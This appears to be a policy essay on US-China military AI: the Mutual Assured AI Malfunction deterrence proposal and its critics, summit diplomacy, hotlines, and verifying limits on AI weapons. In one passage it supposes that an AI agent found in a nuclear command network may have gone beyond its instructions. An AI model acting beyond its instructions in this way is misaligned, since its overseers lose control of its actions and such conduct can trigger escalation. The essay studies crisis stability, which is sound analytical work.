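Ordinary improvements in software might never defeat nuclear deterrence, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence might invent ways to do so. Their examples of the "superweapons" it could bring include a means of finding submarines and mobile launchers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, at the time.

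"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance rather than wait for it to succeed, and that this prospect could deter states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. To limit escalation, the paper recommends that governments discuss these steps in advance, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

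The proposal rests on three premises. The first is that whoever gets superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, and that others could not trust a promise not to do so. The second is that the decisive leap would come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help. The third is that such projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most companies' security is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile.

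### Objections and replies

A state has to detect the dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing than its rivals. A false alarm could start a war. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a race to superintelligence. Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can watch a project closely enough to judge it can steal from it.

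Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself would create these dangers even without their proposal, which at least adds inspections and talks. This is a fair answer to the charge that they invented the problem, but a weaker defence of the threat of sabotage, because a false alarm would do more harm under a policy of sabotage than under a policy of waiting.

**Red lines.** Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI has no red line as clear as a nuclear explosion, which everybody can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of fully automated AI research. They add that vague threats can work too, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example proves little, because rivals may have held back for other reasons.

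The proposed line is also getting harder to detect. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that coding agents' role in AI engineering was arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. If people hand AI research over to AI one task at a time, a rival has to guess when they have handed over the last important task. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, so there would be time to respond. Arnold takes seriously the possibility of a much faster leap.

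In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government from pursuing an AI programme. Giving up the programme would leave the government about as badly off as having it destroyed, so it might as well try. A calculation with invented numbers supports their argument. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, staying out is worth 0, and a sabotaged project wastes 10. Racing is the better choice unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. If the saboteur could also impose a further loss of 50, the threshold would drop to about 63%, but imposing that loss would be retaliation and would invite retaliation in return.

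Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack. They add that a government that insisted on racing would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but this comparison weakens their argument. According to Perry World House, American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away had not succeeded by November 2026, even though Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

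Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also thinks the Cold War analogy counts against MAIM. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would be worth a war. He proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and protect them well enough that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this idea of riding out an attack, modelled on Cold War nuclear forces.

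The two camps therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr would disperse and harden them, while Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals' projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that hardening could look like a drastic escalation. Mazarr's advice is safer if progress stays gradual, and a government can protect its own buildings without anyone's consent. If one country approached a sudden, decisive lead, a hardened project would frighten its rivals more than an exposed one, and promises of restraint might not hold them back. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently see such a moment coming, which is some evidence that dispersal and hardening could work for now.

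### How this fits Schmidt's case for superiority

Schmidt and Work argue that an American lead in military AI would deter China. In the paper with Hendrycks and Wang, Schmidt argues that great powers will not accept a rival's large lead in AI and will attack to prevent it. Both can be true if the lead that deters is modest and the lead that provokes an attack is overwhelming. For example, a lead in cheap drones that could sink an invasion fleet would not threaten any country's survival. The paper rejects an American bid for an AI monopoly, partly because rivals would not tolerate it, but still calls on the United States to compete hard.

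China would have trouble telling the two kinds of lead apart. In Schmidt and Work's example of a future crisis, satellites see missile units moving and underwater sensors detect submarines leaving port. The United States would want that information to defend its ships, but an attacker would need the same information to begin hunting China's nuclear forces. The AI companies that supply the Pentagon are also trying to build far more capable systems. Chinese planners who took Schmidt's paper seriously would have to ask when an American lead justified sabotage, and he has not said when it would.

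In the interview with Gardels, Schmidt said that data centres might themselves become targets, and that the United States, China and Russia should be discussing these dangers now, as the nuclear powers once negotiated limits on testing and on some missiles. The simplest way to reconcile his two arguments would be for the United States to forgo some of what AI could do. It could, for instance, build the drones and the missile defences for its bases but choose not to build a system for tracking Chinese missile submarines. That would give up an advantage that Work's strategy would normally seek, and China would want a way to verify that the United States had kept its word.

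## What rivals have agreed and what they could verify

A government can try to win a competition in military AI and still want to avoid an accidental war. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that Washington and Beijing can cooperate on that basis without trusting each other. A sweeping treaty is out of reach because they do not yet agree on which AI risks are most serious. Waiting until China is desperate for a deal would be a mistake, since an AI model that helped terrorists would endanger both countries, whichever had built it.

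### What the leaders have said

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this sentence from the White House account, and Beijing's summary made the same point. The statement covers only the final decision, not the reports and advice that inform it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of convergence but also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

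After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines far more capable than people.

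Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives Beijing's version, calls the talks an "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The dialogue and the incident channel are seventh on the list. Below the list, Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Beijing's account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, said that AI "must be kept under human control".

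Trade officials have run much of this diplomacy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the plan with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including the dialogue in the trade talks may protect it, because both governments want those talks to continue. But neither official commands any forces, and the military memorandum is handled separately.

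On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

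Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's text does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

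Bessent went further in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from either government contains this agreement, so for now it is one American official's account of a conversation. The 2024 nuclear statement is better documented because both governments published it.

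Bessent's own wording varied between "any military decisions", "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A clash between two drone patrols might not count as major. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each target individually or one who approves 500 in a morning. On the weaker reading, neither military would have to change anything it is known to do now.

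*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By early December, there seemed to be no announcement that the militaries had signed their memorandum. There also seemed to be no public account of a separate November round of the dialogue, though the governments may count Shenzhen as that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

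Wider efforts have produced even fewer binding commitments from the great powers. More than 50 governments have endorsed a 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China and Russia have not. United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons require consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. At a UN meeting there in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated Beijing's earlier warnings about military AI. China also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, by which it presumably means American export controls on chips.

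### Building confidence without limiting weapons

Arms control limits the weapons that states may have or how they may use them. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and, while it was working, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Lonergan points out that the September agreement would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and that it has no means of enforcement or verification.

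She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as hotlines and notifications that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. They are meant to prevent inadvertent and accidental escalation, but they do not replace deterrence because they would not stop a government that had decided to attack. They are easier to accept because neither side gives up a weapon.

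Lonergan thinks the Cold War can offer some guidance, though today's politics and the nature of AI bring new problems and opportunities. *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* (Ashford, 2021) traces these measures to the 1960s, when the crises over Berlin and Cuba frightened both superpowers. They started small, with a hotline between the White House and the Kremlin. In 1967 Washington used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken for a threat, according to The Watch.

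During the Cold War, Soviet and American warships shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred captains from obstructing the other side's formations and from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Captains used agreed signals to announce their maneuvers, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or what they carried. It needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship broke the rules.

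The agreement worked best where both navies mainly wanted to avoid a collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea because Moscow denied that the American ships had a right to be there. Agreed signals could not settle that dispute. The same problem would arise in the Taiwan Strait, where Beijing claims sovereignty and jurisdiction and Washington sends warships through to show that the strait is open to everyone.

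The United States and China already have weaker versions of most of these measures. According to War on the Rocks, they set up a presidential telephone link in 1998 and agreed on a defence line in 2008. They also have a maritime consultation agreement and memoranda from 2014 and 2015 on encounters at sea and in the air. Doshi (2020) judged these less binding, detailed and effective than the 1972 agreement. One reason is that Beijing treats talks as a reward for good relations, so they tend to stop when tension rises and the two sides need them most. China broke off direct military dialogue in 2022, for example.

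The Stimson Center doubts that the US-Soviet agreements are a good template, partly because military talks are hard when Beijing sees Washington as increasingly provocative. Beijing also wants fewer American patrols near its coast, which gives it a motive to keep them a little dangerous. But Zhou, a retired Chinese colonel, argues in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* for verifiable confidence-building measures, and would extend them to AI, cyberspace and space.

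Opening a line of communication does not ensure that the two sides understand each other. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly now so that they can discover such misreadings before a crisis. Channels between the two capitals also do not cover many of the most likely clashes. The Lowy Institute's *US–China strategic stability doesn't reach the water* notes that they do not yet reach coast guards or allies such as the Philippines.

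Older rules also barely cover uncrewed vehicles. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says this would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The article proposes extending US-China agreements to uncrewed vehicles and adding a standard signal that a drone is out of control. The signal would help because a drone that has lost its link cannot explain a fault by radio, as a ship's crew can. But a government would be tempted to fake it, for example to pass off a deliberate flight over a naval base as a malfunction. Letting the other side shoot down any drone showing the signal would remove much of that temptation.

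### What American and Chinese experts propose

In September 2026, two members of a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would give only people the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and health care, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

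Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. The Shenzhen talks two months later showed why a shared definition matters. A useful one would specify what the person must know, how long the person has to decide, and whether the weapon can act before the person decides.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and even reaching the right officials is complicated. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI as well as nuclear weapons. In Washington, the subject is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

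### An intruder in a nuclear command network

Sisson and Jiang both worry that an AI system could get into a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. Suppose technicians in Beijing find an AI agent in the network that carries orders to China's missile units, and its code looks American. Washington may have sent it to block a launch order before a first strike, or only to spy. The agent may also have gone beyond its instructions, or criminals may have stolen it. The technicians could see the same evidence in all four cases.

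A hotline would at least let Beijing ask Washington about the intrusion. Washington might not know about the agent until Beijing called. An American official might say that nobody ordered the intrusion, or that the government was still investigating, and either answer could discourage Beijing from acting at once.

A government's denial that it is about to attack proves little by itself, because a government planning an attack would probably deny it too. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance that an American attack is coming. They expect Washington to issue a denial 95% of the time if it is not planning an attack and 90% of the time if it is. After the denial, they should still put the chance at about 19%. In the earlier example of a war over Taiwan, China did better to strike first once it put that chance above one in six, or about 17%, so the denial would not have changed its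 decision.

Help would be much stronger evidence of innocence than a denial. Washington could shut the agent down from its end and tell Chinese technicians how to remove what was left. If an innocent government would do this 80% of the time and a guilty one 5% of the time, receiving help would cut the chance that the incident was an attack from 20% to about 1.5%. But if no help came, the chance would rise to 54%. An innocent Washington that responded slowly could therefore look guilty, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand how long such help should take.

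Washington would also be reluctant to give that help because it would show China how an American hacking tool worked. If the agent had been sent to spy, Washington could reassure China by saying it was only reading Chinese messages, but few officials would want to admit that. A caller who was preparing an attack could also use the line to stall.

Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, doubts the value of the existing crisis line between the United States and China, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She wrote that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline for AI incidents would need duty officers with authority to pass on technical facts without waiting for a political decision.

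In Jiang's other scenario, one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, the other side mistakes the reaction for an attack, and both retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A hotline would be too slow to prevent this. A rule that lets defensive software block an intruder but not pursue it into a foreign network would help more, and a government could adopt it without waiting for its rival.

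The reporting part has a good Cold War model. Lawfare suggests building an AI hotline on the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. In the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if it could create a risk of nuclear war. That comes close to describing the AI intruder, but China is not a party to the agreement.

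### Checking code and checking conduct

A New START inspector could count the warheads on a missile. If the United States and China promised that their drones would attack only after a person approved, an inspector might find that the software required approval, but an engineer could remove the requirement the next day.

A partial remedy is to take a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. On a later visit, the inspector could check the fingerprint without reading the program. But the inspector would have to trust the weapon's own computer to report it correctly, and each update would need a new fingerprint. If the Pentagon fields new models every 30 days, an annual inspection would check about one version in twelve.

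The fingerprint also does not show what the program does. To find out, inspectors would have to study the program or test it on many examples, which would also show them how the weapon recognises targets and what fools it. A Chinese inspector who discovered that American software mistook a certain kind of net for vegetation would know how to hide China's launchers. The logs that NSCAI suggested for spot checks would reveal less, but a government that wanted to cheat could edit them.

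Physical violations are harder to undo than changes to software. Suppose a country promises to keep armed drones out of 100 coastal bases but keeps them at five. Inspectors who pick ten bases at random each year have about a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five in the first year, and about a 93% chance over five years. To hide the drones before each visit, the country would have to move them, and a satellite might see this. If the violation is only a software setting, staff can switch it back after the inspectors arrive but before they check it, so more visits hardly help.

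Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, propose limiting actions that can lead to escalation instead of the capabilities behind them. This suits AI well, because a rival can see much of what a machine does without seeing its code. The examples below include two suggestions from War on the Rocks, to keep armed drones out of certain zones and to ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

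| Limit | What a rival could observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not decide to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Any change in the software |
| AI may not start a cyberattack on nuclear command | The intrusion, if the victim finds it | Whether a person ordered it |
| No armed drones inside an agreed zone | Drones crossing the line | Weapons hidden inside a surveillance drone |
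| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Tests, special storage and handling equipment | A few weapons fitted in secret |
| No attacks on warning satellites | The attack itself | Preparations for it |

Countries can verify limits on targets by monitoring their own systems. China already searches its nuclear networks for intruders, and the United States already watches over its satellites, so neither would have to let in foreign inspectors. But the victim finds out only after the other side has broken the rule. Limits on deployments and tests can give earlier warning. Russia would probably refuse a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles, since it has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

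Observable limits leave out much of what worries critics of military AI. An exclusion zone that keeps two swarms apart would prevent the battle over a glint of sunlight in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, but it would not restrict software used at a headquarters to warn a general of a coming attack.

### Whether restraint binds only the honest

Many people in Washington and Beijing would object that a promise nobody can check restrains only the side that keeps it. Schmidt's warning about an "asymmetry of restraint" is a version of this objection. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a strong example. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, and the treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed, had no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

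Some limits are worth keeping even if the rival cheats. Nixon gave up American biological weapons before a treaty required it, largely because the United States had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones, and did not want to encourage poorer countries to make them. The Soviet programme was a serious danger, but keeping an American one would not have removed that danger.

Two rules for AI show when each side of this argument is right. The numbers are invented and represent what a government gains by keeping each rule instead of breaking it.

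| Rule | If the rival keeps it too | If the rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve any cyberattack on nuclear command | +9 | +6 |
| A person must approve every drone attack | +3 | −10 |

Approving a cyberattack on nuclear command costs a little speed and avoids a small chance of a catastrophic crisis, so each government does better to keep the first rule whatever its rival does. Approving every drone attack prevents some mistakes, but in a battle against drones that need no approval it could mean defeat. If the chance that the rival complies is c, the second rule is worth

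3c − 10(1 − c) = 13c − 10

which is positive only if c is above about 77%. Here verification matters a great deal, and it is also hardest. Schmidt's warning is persuasive for the second rule and much less so for the first.

An agreement on the first rule could help even if governments would follow it anyway. In the crisis over the AI intruder, Chinese leaders who knew that American doctrine forbade such an attack without a human order would have some reason to consider a malfunction. An agreement would also give an official in either country a reason to refuse when a commander wanted to automate more. But the benefit may be limited. American planners still prepare for the possibility that China will use nuclear weapons first, even though it has promised since 1964 never to do so.

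Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear questions. This is plausible because a government's own interest most clearly favours restraint in these cases. The alternatives also look poor, since New START has ended and the 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty broke up without an agreed document.

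A government can also adopt limits before its rivals do. War on the Rocks suggests that the United States could benefit from adopting its proposed rules for drones even if China does not. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests, and dozens of countries later made the same promise, though China and Russia did not. The United States gave up little, since debris from such tests threatens its own satellites, and others can use radar to check whether it has kept the promise.

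The United States would find it much harder to promise to give up a system for tracking Chinese missile submarines. The ships, drones and seabed microphones in such a system are partly visible, but the US Navy needs the same equipment to find the attack submarines that threaten its carriers. China could not tell from the equipment which submarines the software was following. A promise to keep American submarines and underwater drones out of the waters where China's missile submarines patrol would be easier to check, because China could listen for intruders, but it would first have to reveal roughly where those waters are.
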